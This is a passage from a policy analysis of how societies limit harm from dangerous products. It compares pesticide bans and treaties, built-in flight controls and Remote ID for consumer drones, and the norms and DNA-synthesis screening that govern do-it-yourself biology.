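A ban can therefore prevent a death by keeping dangerous products out of reach, because the crisis may pass before the person acts. If the person does act, they are more likely to survive a less toxic product, as the Bangladeshi hospital figures suggest. Survivors rarely die by suicide later; Rubbo and colleagues put the figure at fewer than 5% of people who harm themselves.

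This also explains why the bans could succeed against a harm that takes only one act, despite some leakage. A person in a sudden crisis is unlikely to look for a smuggler. The same ban would do much less to stop someone who had spent months planning to poison other people, because they would have time to find an illegal supplier or a different poison.

Restricting access does not remove the reasons for suicide. Knipe and colleagues' *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* (2014) found that the bans appeared to help young men and older women most. Young women still had the highest suicide rate among Sri Lankan women, and the researchers thought this group might need other kinds of help.

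### Sri Lanka's sudden ban of 2021

In April 2021 Sri Lanka's government announced a ban on importing synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, and put it into force within weeks. The president, Gotabaya Rajapaksa, had promised to move the country to organic farming over ten years. The government was also running short of foreign currency to pay for imports.

Farmers could not get enough organic fertiliser, and many had no practical replacement for the pesticides. Harvests of rice and tea fell, food prices rose, and the government had to import rice. After farmers protested for months, the government lifted most of the ban in November 2021.

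| | The ban of 2008–2011 | The ban of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Three pesticides | Nearly all synthetic pesticides and fertilisers |
| Time to adapt | Three years | Weeks |
| Basis for the choice | Hospital records of deaths | A general aim of organic farming, and a currency shortage |
| Alternatives for farmers | Other pesticides already on sale | Too little organic fertiliser, few alternatives to pesticides |
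| Outcome | Ban remained, rice yields rose | Government reversed it within seven months |

Both bans relied on import controls. In 2021 the government succeeded in cutting off supplies that farmers could not yet replace, so weak enforcement was not the main problem. Much of the damage probably came from the lack of fertiliser, so nobody can tell from this case how much harm a sudden ban on pesticides alone would have done.

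### Illegal and counterfeit pesticides

Registration protects people only if the container holds what the regulator approved. Counterfeiters put copies of a registered brand's label on a diluted product, a different chemical or a banned one. A farmer usually can't tell the difference until the crop fails or somebody falls ill. Other traders smuggle in genuine products that are legal or cheaper in a neighbouring country.

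The illegal pesticide trade is large enough to occupy police forces even in rich countries with strict rules. In 2020, a Europol-coordinated operation seized 1,346 tonnes of illegal pesticides. Seizures don't measure how much gets through, and estimates of the illegal share of the market vary widely.

Pesticide bought lawfully before a ban also remains available afterwards. In South Korea, deaths fell fastest over the first three years, which Kim and colleagues attribute to farmers gradually using up the paraquat they already had. A government can remove old stock sooner by buying it back or collecting it.

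### The Stockholm and Rotterdam conventions

Two treaties help governments control pesticides that cross borders. The Stockholm Convention, adopted in 2001, covers chemicals that persist in the environment, travel long distances and build up in living things. Members must end production and use of most listed chemicals, apart from specific exemptions. Bangladesh, for example, banned three pesticides in 2007 to comply with the treaty.

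DDT is the best-known exception. It was once a common farm insecticide, but it also kills the mosquitoes that spread malaria. The Stockholm Convention lets countries use it against disease-carrying insects if they follow WHO guidance and have no safe, effective and affordable alternative. They must notify the treaty's secretariat and report how much they use. The exemption let countries end farm use without taking DDT away from malaria programmes, though stocks meant for public health can be diverted back to farming.

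The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 does not ban anything. It requires "prior informed consent", which works as follows:

1. Countries in at least two regions of the world report that they have banned or severely restricted a chemical. For a hazardous pesticide product, a report of poisonings from one developing country can be enough.
2. A committee of experts reviews the evidence and may recommend listing the chemical.
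3. The members decide whether to list it.
4. Once they have listed it, each country states whether it accepts imports, refuses them or accepts them on conditions. Exporting countries must make their companies respect the answer.
5. A country that refuses imports must also stop producing the chemical for its own market, so that it can't use the treaty to protect a local manufacturer.

Step 3 is the difficult one, because the members must agree by consensus and a few governments can block a listing that nearly all the others want. The expert committee recommended listing a concentrated form of paraquat, but objections have kept it off the list since 2013. Members agreed to list a concentrated form of fenthion only in 2025, ten years after they first considered it. The Stockholm Convention avoids this deadlock by letting a three-quarters majority decide when all efforts at consensus fail. In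 2015 its members voted to list pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, over India's objections.

In 2023 several governments proposed a way to list chemicals under the Rotterdam Convention without consensus, but the proposal failed. Defenders of consensus argue that countries are more likely to carry out decisions they have accepted. Some exporting countries also fear that buyers will treat a listing as a ban, although it is not one under the treaty.

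When a listing is blocked, importing countries go without information and without exporters' help in enforcing a refusal to import, but they can still act alone. More than 70 countries have banned paraquat without a Rotterdam listing.

### Decisions on chlorpyrifos and paraquat in 2025 and 2026

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide that may harm children's developing brains. In 2025 the members of the Stockholm Convention added it to the treaty's list of chemicals to eliminate, with exemptions for certain crops and pests. The United States has never ratified the treaty. The EPA ended the use of chlorpyrifos on food crops in 2021, but a federal court overturned that decision in 2023, and the agency then proposed to keep allowing the insecticide on eleven crops.

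Recent decisions on paraquat in rich countries have mostly concerned a possible link with Parkinson's disease, over which its makers also face lawsuits. In June 2026 Vermont became the first US state to ban paraquat (Associated Press, *Vermont is the first state to ban paraquat*, 2026). Australia's regulator decided against a ban the same month but imposed new conditions (Case, *Australia clears paraquat and diquat for continued use*, 2026).

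In July the manufacturer Syngenta said it would stop selling paraquat in Australia after the new rules, according to SEJ's *Herbicide Paraquat, Banned In 70 Countries, To Be Pulled In Australia* (2026). The conditions may have made sales less worthwhile, though the company could have had other reasons. Because the patents have expired, other suppliers can keep selling paraquat there if they meet the conditions.

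In August 2026 all manufacturers of paraquat products voluntarily cancelled their California registrations, according to the California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *DPR Announces Voluntary Cancellation of All Pesticide Products Containing Paraquat-Dichloride* (2026). Without a registered product, nobody can lawfully bring new supplies into the state for sale. Sellers have two years to sell or destroy existing stocks, after which using paraquat in the state will be illegal, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *California to End Use of Deadly, Parkinson's-Linked Paraquat* (2026).

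## Controls built into the product: consumer drones

Sri Lanka could take three pesticides off the market because farmers had others to use, but few governments want to do the same with drones, which farmers, film crews, police forces and hobbyists rely on. The danger depends mostly on where a drone flies, for example into the path of an airliner or over a prison wall. Regulators and manufacturers have therefore tried to build flight limits into the drones themselves.

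### What a built-in control is

A rule addressed to users works by telling them what is forbidden and punishing some of those who do it anyway. A built-in control is part of the product, so it works at the moment of use, even if the user has never heard of the rule. A speed limiter in a car's engine, unlike a speed limit, is a built-in control. The filler inlets meant to keep leaded petrol out of new American cars were another. 3D printers designed to block gun parts and AI models trained to decline dangerous requests rely on the same idea.

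A built-in control covers only the products whose makers include it, so a government must either require manufacturers to include it or rely on them to do so voluntarily. Users also keep the product, and some have the time and skill to defeat the control.

The measures that apply to drones vary in how much they leave to the pilot:

| Measure | Built into the drone? | Effect when a pilot heads for a forbidden zone |
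|---|---|---|
| Owner registration | No, it is a duty on the owner | None, but police may be able to trace the owner later |
| Weight class | Partly, since the maker designs to a limit | None, but a light drone does less damage |
| Remote ID | Yes, or in an add-on module | None, but people nearby can identify the drone and look for the pilot |
| Geofencing that warns | Yes | The pilot sees an alert and can carry on |
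| Geofencing that refuses | Yes | The drone will not enter |

Weight matters because a drone that is twice as heavy hits with twice the energy at the same speed. At 19 metres per second (about 68 km/h), a 250-gram drone carries about 45 joules and a 4-kilogram drone about 720. In the United States, hobbyists don't have to register a drone that weighs 250 grams or less, and the Chinese manufacturer DJI sells models that weigh 249 grams.

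Remote ID is a radio signal that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a "digital license plate". *Drones* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains how it works. The drone uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to broadcast an identifier, its position, altitude and speed, and the time. Nearby phones and other receivers can pick up the signal. It does not contain the owner's name, so police have to match the identifier to the FAA's registration records. Built-in Remote ID also broadcasts the pilot's position during the flight, while an add-on module broadcasts the takeoff location instead, which the pilot may have left.

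Geofencing compares the drone's satellite position with a stored map of restricted zones. Depending on the software, the drone warns the pilot or goes no further. The map needs regular updates because some restrictions last only for a football match or a wildfire.

### From registration to Remote ID in the United States

The FAA began registering drone owners in December 2015, just before many people were expected to get drones for Christmas. John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist, sued. Congress had told the FAA in 2012 not to make any new rules about model aircraft, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court agreed with Taylor that registration was such a rule. Congress restored registration for hobbyists that December. In 2018 it repealed the 2012 ban on new model aircraft rules, so the FAA could apply Remote ID to hobbyists.

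The FAA published its Remote ID rule in January 2021. An earlier draft would also have required drones to send their position over the internet, but the agency dropped this requirement after finding it much harder to implement than expected. Manufacturers had to comply by September 2022 and pilots by September 2023. Many pilots could not comply in time, so the FAA gave itself discretion to overlook violations until March 2024. Tyler Brennan, a drone user, argued in court that Remote ID amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant, but an appeals court rejected his challenge in 2022.

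### Product classes in the European Union

The EU puts more of its rules into the product. Since January 2024, a new drone for ordinary low-risk flying normally has to carry a class label, and the label determines how close to people the pilot may fly:

| Class | Weight limit | Main built-in requirements | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Under 250 g | Limits on speed and height | May fly over bystanders, but not crowds |
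| C1 | Under 900 g, or a low impact energy | Limits on speed and height, remote identification, geo-awareness | Must not deliberately fly over bystanders |
| C2 | Under 4 kg | Height limit, remote identification, geo-awareness, usually a low-speed mode | 30 metres from bystanders, or 5 in low-speed mode |
| C3 | Under 25 kg | Height limit, remote identification, geo-awareness | Away from bystanders and 150 metres from built-up areas |
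| C4 | Under 25 kg | No automatic flight beyond basic stabilisation | As for C3 |

Geo-aware drones warn their pilots about restricted zones, but EU law does not require the drones to prevent pilots from flying into them. The classes give manufacturers a commercial reason to make drones lighter and safer, since customers can fly such drones in more places. The United States also has weight categories for flights over people, but it relies more on a single Remote ID rule that covers nearly all drones owners must register.

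### What the figures measure

The FAA had more than a million drones on its register in December 2024, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). It estimated the whole fleet at about 2.4 million at the end of 2022. The gap does not measure how many owners ignore the law, because a hobbyist registers once for any number of drones and the lightest ones are exempt.

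Compliance with Remote ID is also uncertain. Commercial UAV News' *Understanding and Contextualizing the DJI Drones GEO System Updates* predicted low compliance among owners of older drones, who must buy a module or fly only in designated areas. It also disputed DJI's claim that Remote ID makes enforcement much easier.

The FAA says it receives more than 100 reports of drones near airports each month. These are sightings, mostly by pilots, who may see an object for a second or two and can mistake a bird or a balloon for a drone. Many drones also pass unseen. Reported sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport in December 2018 and disrupted about 1,000 flights, but police never found the culprit.

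Security agencies watch for drones more closely at major events. By 20 June 2026, nine days after the football World Cup began, they had recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace around the US venues, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule on How Local Law Enforcement*. Remote ID had been compulsory for more than two years, so it did not prevent all incursions, though nobody knows how many more there would have been without it.

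Remote ID is supposed to help police find the pilot, but the GAO audit found that they were poorly equipped to use it. Local forces knew little about it and had received no guidance from the FAA. To find out who owned a drone, they had to ask one of the FAA's 25 law enforcement agents, who typically replied within 48 hours, while consumer drones stay in the air for perhaps half an hour. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO interviewed said they needed the information in real time. The FAA and the Department of Homeland Security were building a system to provide it, but neither had a timetable. Fox News' *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool* later reported that local police still could not search the register themselves.

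### How DJI's no-fly zones came and went

DJI, the world's largest drone maker, voluntarily introduced geofencing in 2013. Industry estimates commonly put its share of the consumer market at 70% or more. Because so many pilots flew DJI drones, the company's decision covered much of the market without any law.

Fortune (2015) described a "mandatory" update that would stop DJI's drones in the United States and Europe from entering restricted airspace. A rival, 3D Robotics, had its own version. A bill in Congress to require such geofencing had stalled. DJI let users unlock some zones if they had an account verified with a credit card or phone number. DJI did not require government registration, but it said investigators might be able to get the verification details after an incident.

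In January 2024, DJI began warning pilots about restricted areas instead of blocking flights there, first in Britain and several EU countries. On 13 January 2025 it did the same in the United States, where former no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones" that the pilot can enter after an alert. DJI said that regulators held the pilot responsible for each flight and had never made geofencing compulsory, and that its zones did not always match the FAA's. It also said that commercial pilots and emergency services could often get FAA approval instantly, but then had to wait for DJI's staff to review a separate request to unlock the drone.

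Some observers suspected that the change was connected to a law Congress had just passed, which threatened DJI's access to the US market. DJI denied that the change had anything to do with politics, and the earlier change in Europe supports its account. DJI also said there was no evidence that the European change had increased risk, but it published no figures.

Critics pointed to a DJI drone that had just hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles (The Droning Company, *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones*, 2025). The collision happened on 9 January, four days before the US change, so if anything it showed the limits of the old system. The pilot later pleaded guilty, and his lawyers said he had relied on the drone's geofencing, which had failed.

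Because geofencing depended on DJI, governments could benefit from it without passing a law or inspecting anything. But DJI could also end most of the protection with a software update, without any regulator's agreement.

### The US measures against foreign-made drones

The United States has since restricted DJI and other foreign manufacturers for different reasons. Drones contain radio transmitters, so companies generally can't sell new models without approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In December 2025 the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to its "Covered List" of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New foreign models could no longer get approval unless they qualified for an exception. Shops could still sell models that already had approval, and owners could still fly them.

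The security assessment in the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) cites surveillance, data theft and the risk that a foreign company could disable drones through software updates. It also argues that the United States needs its own drone industry in case of war. It mentions attacks on crowds, but a careless pilot is just as dangerous with an American drone. The exceptions reflect the aim of building a domestic industry. The FCC (2026) exempts toy drones, products that meet a "Buy American" standard and drones on a list cleared by the military. It also exempts individual foreign models as long as their makers follow an agreed plan to move production to the United States.

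The security and safety aims can conflict, because a manufacturer that can update every drone's map of restricted zones overnight can also disable the drones just as quickly. The ban may also divide the market among more companies, which would make another voluntary scheme like DJI's harder to arrange, although a law could still bind them all.

Sellers get around the ban in familiar ways. In July 2026 the FCC proposed fines totaling about $200,000 against eight companies for not answering its questions. Some of them were allegedly selling banned brands under new names. *Latest FCC, DOJ, DHS Actions on Drones Indicate an Increased Focus* (Inman, Goel and colleagues, 2026) also describes a draft order against devices that contain certain electronic parts from blacklisted companies.

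That month the FCC also proposed to stop imports and sales of some models it had already approved. The proposal would not make it illegal to fly a drone that someone already owns, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (Popa, 2026) reports that the FCC wanted to ban DJI models with thermal cameras, laser scanners or spraying equipment. Farmers and sheriffs use such drones, and 98.6% of responses to the consultation opposed the plan, according to TechRadar's *The FCC's drone ban brands ordinary consumer tech as 'military-grade'*. The respondents are not a representative sample, but the figure suggests how heavily the ban would burden lawful users.

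DJI is separately fighting its place on a Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support the Chinese military. In August 2026, an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider the case, according to *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026).

### Drones built from parts, and the war in Ukraine

Hobbyists have long built drones from separately sold motors, batteries, frames and electronics. A home-built drone has no geofencing unless its builder adds it, and regulators have no manufacturer to hold responsible.

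For home-built drones, regulators go back to rules for the user. In the United States, the pilot must usually attach a Remote ID module or stay within an area the FAA has set aside for drones without Remote ID. The EU allows home-built drones without a class label but generally requires all but the lightest to fly far from people. Both approaches work well for hobbyists who want to obey the law, but someone planning an attack can ignore them.

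The war in Ukraine shows how far cheap drones can spread without such controls. Ukrainian officials reported that the country made more than a million small drones in 2024, many from commercial parts. DJI, the dominant manufacturer, suspended its business in both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but its drones continued to reach both armies through other buyers.

An army has money, engineers and organised supply lines, so the war is weak evidence of how many lone criminals would build a drone. It does show that the parts are cheap and plentiful enough for determined groups to avoid built-in controls altogether. The FCC's list restricts motors, batteries and flight controllers only if they are foreign-made, and it does not require American parts to carry any safety control.

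### Powers to stop a drone in flight

Governments need other measures for pilots who ignore or avoid built-in controls. Until recently, American police could do little about a drone in the air. Taking over its radio link could break laws on wiretapping and hacking, and shooting it down could count as destroying an aircraft. Congress exempted some federal agencies in 2018, and in December 2025 the SAFER SKIES Act extended similar powers to state and local police and prison services.

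An interim rule that took effect in July 2026 sets the conditions for police to detect, disable or seize drones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). Officers can qualify to detect drones through a free online course. Those who will disable or seize them generally need a two-week residential course run by the FBI. They may act only against a credible threat and with proportionate force, and must notify the FAA within five minutes of activating their equipment. The powers expire at the end of 2031, according to the FCC.

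By 1 July 2026 the FBI centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, in a country with roughly 18,000 police agencies. In October, 29 governors asked for more training (Walsh, *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*, 2026). The following month, five federal departments agreed on a joint process for evaluating and deploying counter-drone equipment, partly to make sure it does not interfere with passenger aircraft (Newsroom America, *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace*, 2026).

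In May 2026 the FAA proposed letting operators of power stations and other sensitive sites apply for flight restrictions if they can receive Remote ID signals. In *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) objected that people with bad intentions are the least likely to broadcast a compliant signal. They want the government to confirm that private sites may also use other kinds of radio detection.

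### Is it worth stopping only the careless?

The value of a built-in control depends on how much of the harm comes from careless users. Suppose, for illustration, that pilots enter restricted airspace 1,000 times a year, 950 times by mistake and 50 times deliberately. A control prevents 80% of the mistakes but only 10% of the deliberate flights:

| | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken flights | 950 | 190 | 80% |
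| Deliberate flights | 50 | 45 | 10% |
| All flights | 1,000 | 235 | 77% |
| Total harm, if both kinds are equally harmful | 1,000 | 235 | 77% |
| Total harm, if a deliberate flight does 100 times as much | 5,950 | 4,690 | 21% |

Supporters can point out that the control works well if the main danger is an accidental collision, since a passenger jet that hits a drone is in the same danger whatever the drone's operator intended. The control also makes deliberate flights easier to find, because their share of the total rises from 5% to 19% and police have fewer false alarms to investigate. Remote ID can help in a similar way without preventing any flights. Justice Department officials told GAO that it could help the FBI distinguish registered drones from unregistered ones that might have a criminal purpose.

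Opponents can point out that the control barely affects the worst cases but burdens lawful users on every flight. When a fire service has to wait for a company to unlock its drone, the delay may matter more than the risk of a collision. People may also fly less carefully if they rely on the control to stop them, and it can fail.

The case for some built-in control seems strong at airports, because accidents are a real danger there and many pilots don't know the rules. It is much weaker for preventing attacks on crowds or power stations, where governments would probably do more good by spending money on detection and trained officers. Drones could also refuse flights without burdening lawful users as much as DJI's did. Much of the delay came from making pilots get permission twice, which DJI could have avoided by unlocking the drone automatically once the FAA had approved the flight.

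## Norms and supplier screening: do-it-yourself biology

Drone makers can build flight limits into their products, but nobody can build similar limits into amateur biology labs, because hobbyists assemble them from separate, often second-hand equipment, and a centrifuge works the same way on any sample. Safety has therefore depended largely on norms among amateurs. Companies that make DNA to order have added screening, which also works on customers who don't share those norms.

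### What amateur biologists can do

Do-it-yourself biology is biological experimentation outside universities, companies and government laboratories. People do it in garages, kitchens, shared workshops and community laboratories, where members pool money for equipment. The movement began in American cities in the early 2000s. In 2005 the researcher Rob Carlson wrote that a home genetic engineering laboratory could cost as little as $1,000 on eBay, according to Brookings' *Do-it-yourself biology shows safety risks of an open innovation movement*. Kits sold online now let a beginner add a gene to harmless bacteria or yeast.

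*Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013) gives the best picture of what amateurs do. It reports the first survey of the movement, which had 359 respondents. In the previous two years, about 45% had added a gene to bacteria and 13% had synthesised a gene. Of the 210 people who answered a question about organisms, 12 had worked with material that needs more than the lowest level of precautions. Most of this material was human cell lines, which do not cause disease on their own.

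Making a dangerous new virus would take the skills of an experienced virologist and access to pathogens. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from written instructions. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* argues that amateurs have struggled with even basic experiments because they lack this knowledge, and that trained biologists tend to do the more sophisticated work in community laboratories.

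Many people in the movement are trained biologists, however, and some could do much more than a beginner with a kit. The word "amateur" describes where they work more accurately than what they know. In a 2021 survey of 152 participants, reported in *Extra-institutional science* (Eireiner, 2025), three-quarters had a degree in the natural sciences or were studying for one, 21% worked in academia, and another 35% had done so before.

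Both surveys relied on volunteers, and anyone working in secret would have had good reason not to answer. Only 8% of respondents in 2013 worked exclusively at home, but the true share may be higher. In interviews for *Make your own laboratory* (Eireiner, 2025), Canadians talked casually about their home laboratories, while some people in Germany and Britain avoided the subject.

### When a norm holds

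People follow a norm, which has no legal force, because they agree with it or because breaking it would cost them other members' respect, help or company. Norms hold best when members know one another, can see what others do, care about their standing and teach newcomers how to behave. A community laboratory meets these conditions much better than a spare room does:

| Condition | Community laboratory | Working alone at home |
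|---|---|---|
| Members know one another | They share benches and equipment | Perhaps only online |
| Conduct is visible | Mostly | Only what the person chooses to post |
| Standing matters | A member can lose access to the laboratory | The person already owns the equipment |
| Newcomers learn the rules | Safety training before laboratory work | Only if they look for guidance |

BioCurious, a community laboratory in Silicon Valley, requires everyone who does laboratory work there, including professional scientists, to complete safety training. Its safety committee reviews requests to use organisms not on an approved list and can change or reject an experiment. These rules have no legal force, but the laboratory can enforce them because it controls the equipment.

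### From Asilomar to the codes of 2011

Biologists often cite the Asilomar meeting as proof that scientists can restrain themselves. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment.

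The pause held under nearly ideal conditions. Few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew one another, and a scientist who broke the pause could hardly have published the results without revealing it. The norm also soon had formal support, because in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that bound the researchers it funded. This fits Korzekwa's conclusion that norms work best when enforceable rules back them. The guidelines did not bind private companies, and rules tied to federal money still have this gap.

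Amateur biologists tried to follow the Asilomar example before anything went wrong. DIYbio.org, an online hub for the movement, worked on safety with the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, using money from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, according to Bionity's *Responsible science for do-it-yourself biologists*. In 2011 European and North American groups met separately and each drafted a short code of ethics. Both codes call for openness, safety, education and peaceful purposes. The Europeans added modesty and accountability, and the North Americans added respect for the environment and the freedom to tinker.

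The codes are less strict than the Asilomar recommendations for professionals, because they don't name any experiments that people should avoid. They also carry no penalties, and people can buy a kit without signing one. They are probably most useful for teaching newcomers. In 2013 DIYbio.org added a website where amateurs could ask professional biosafety officers questions.

### The FBI's outreach

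In 2004 the FBI investigated Steve Kurtz, an American artist, after emergency workers noticed laboratory equipment and bacteria in his home. The bacteria were harmless, and prosecutors never charged him with bioterrorism. They accused him of fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008. After that the FBI changed its approach to amateurs. Its agents visited community laboratories and spoke at events, and in 2012 the bureau paid for hobbyists from several countries to attend a meeting in California.

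Supporters of FBI outreach say it gives amateurs someone to call about a worrying request and teaches agents what a harmless laboratory looks like. Grushkin and his co-authors reported that most directors of US community laboratories had relationships with the FBI. Critics, many of them in Europe, objected that the bureau was recruiting hobbyists to watch one another and treating a hobby as a security threat. Members who fear a visit from an agent may also become less open, which would weaken norms that depend partly on openness. The FBI has published little evidence of whether its contacts ever prevented harm.

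Canada took a gentler approach. Its Public Health Agency hosted national meetings of amateur biologists in 2016 and 2020, and many of the people Eireiner interviewed said the meetings had helped them form lasting connections. Amateurs can ask a health agency for safety advice without going to the body that might arrest them, but a health agency is less able to investigate a real threat.

### Self-experimentation and the laws on kits

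The best-known breaches happened in front of an audience. In October 2017 Josiah Zayner, who ran a company that sold gene-editing kits, injected his own arm with a gene-editing mixture at a conference and streamed it online. In February 2018 Aaron Traywick, the head of a small biotechnology company, injected himself with an untested herpes treatment on stage in Texas. Many amateur biologists criticised the stunts, but both men got the attention they were rewarded with from outside the community, so its disapproval did them little harm. Zayner later said he regretted his injection because he feared somebody would copy him and get hurt.

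California responded with a 2019 law that took effect in January 2020. Anyone selling a gene therapy kit in the state must state on the website and the package that the kit is not for self-administration. The law does not ban the kits or restrict who can buy them. A label may stop a buyer who misunderstands what a kit is for, but it would not have stopped Zayner, who already knew the product well.

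Germany allows genetic engineering only in a registered or licensed facility with qualified supervision, even when the organism is harmless. In 2017 the responsible federal authority warned that people who used gene-editing kits at home could face fines of up to €50,000. That year Bavarian officials also tested kits from an American supplier and found bacteria that can cause disease. Norms could not have protected buyers, because neither the buyers nor other hobbyists could see the contamination.

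The German approach has drawbacks. State agencies oversee laboratories there, but their procedures are designed for conventional institutions, and Eireiner found that amateurs could struggle to find the right official to ask. Britain's Health and Safety Executive is more hands-off but gives amateurs a contact point. A strict licence rule may also encourage people to keep quiet about home laboratories, which would fit the reticence Eireiner encountered.

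### How DNA suppliers screen orders

Few amateurs, or professionals, make long pieces of DNA themselves. They send the sequence they want to a company, which synthesises the DNA and posts it to them. This makes the supplier a chokepoint, and a useful one, because the supplier sees the design before anyone has the product. Screening has two parts:

1. **Checking the customer.** The supplier confirms who is ordering and whether that person has a plausible reason to want the product.
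2. **Checking the sequence.** Software compares the order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, a specialist reviews the order, and the supplier may ask for more information, refuse the order or report it.

Both checks are needed, since a vaccine laboratory can have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. Customer checks also support the norms of community laboratories. Some suppliers are reluctant to send DNA to private homes, so an amateur may need to order through an established laboratory, and then other people know about the project.

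*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that scientists showed in 2002 that they could build poliovirus chemically, and that private organisations began working on ways to prevent misuse. Screening software for voluntary use followed in the mid-2000s. In 2009 leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol, which they updated in 2017 (*Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, The Scientist). The protocol covers checks on customers and on the sequences they order, record keeping, and reports to the authorities.

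The protocol was also a norm, but one among companies. Screening takes staff time and delays some orders, so a supplier that skips it can charge less and deliver faster. Audits of suppliers have found gaps in their screening. Desktop synthesisers, which make DNA in the user's own laboratory, weaken the protocol further because the user no longer has to order each piece from a company.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out 2030 goals for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants enough secrecy that a malicious buyer can't easily work out which suppliers are lax. This secrecy is the opposite of the amateurs' norm of openness, and it makes progress harder for outsiders to judge.

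### From voluntary screening to binding rules

The United States first tied screening to research funding. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework under President Biden's executive order on AI. Anyone receiving federal funding for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the framework (ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). Parts were due to take effect on 26 April 2025 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*). Nine days after that date, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

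The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the security non-profit the Nuclear Threat Initiative, compares it with the earlier framework:

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same group |
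| Evidence that a supplier screens | Mostly its own statement | Verification and testing by NIST, the federal standards institute |
| Desktop synthesisers | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers asked to report them | Screening systems also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |

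Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against a whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise their staff. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Most of the policy's weaknesses come from its reliance on funding. It does not cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals, so an amateur can still buy from a supplier that does not screen. A future president can change the policy without Congress, and NIST's work depends on money that Congress has not guaranteed. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of coverage by the journal *Science*, reports the views of three American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford considered the move from voluntary to verified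 screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT agreed that it would make misuse harder but found some important wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only within the United States and that screening can't cover every route to a dangerous pathogen. She also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help against natural outbreaks too.

Bills in both houses of Congress would go further, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine them into one law covering every supplier. Large American DNA manufacturers support such a law. Their position resembles that of the refrigerator makers that could afford a more expensive coolant only if their competitors also had to buy it. In June 2026 leaders of the DNA companies signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according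 to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Industry support can also distort a rule, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves, among the policy's risks.

Other governments are moving in the same direction. Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, as the advocacy group ARI (2026) notes. New Zealand is also working on the issue. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to American customers. That would work best on large exporters and poorly on a supplier that sells only in its own country.

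### Norms, difficulty or luck

No publicly known outbreak or biological attack has begun in a community laboratory. In 2012 *The Atlantic* published a scenario in which anonymous biohackers design a virus to kill the US president in 2016, and nothing like it happened. Norms may be part of the reason, but so may the difficulty of the work, the rarity of people who want to cause mass harm, and luck.

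The clean record can't rule out luck. DIYbio.org dates from 2008, so the organised movement is about 18 years old. If the chance of a serious incident is the same every year, and each year is independent, the chance of 18 years without one is (1 − annual risk)^18:

| Annual risk of a serious incident | Chance of none in 18 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 83% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 15% | 5% |

The record is therefore strong evidence only against an annual risk of about 15% or more. The true risk may be far lower, but even 5% a year would be alarming for a harm that a single act could cause. The early years are also weak evidence about later ones, because the movement was smaller then and had less capable equipment.

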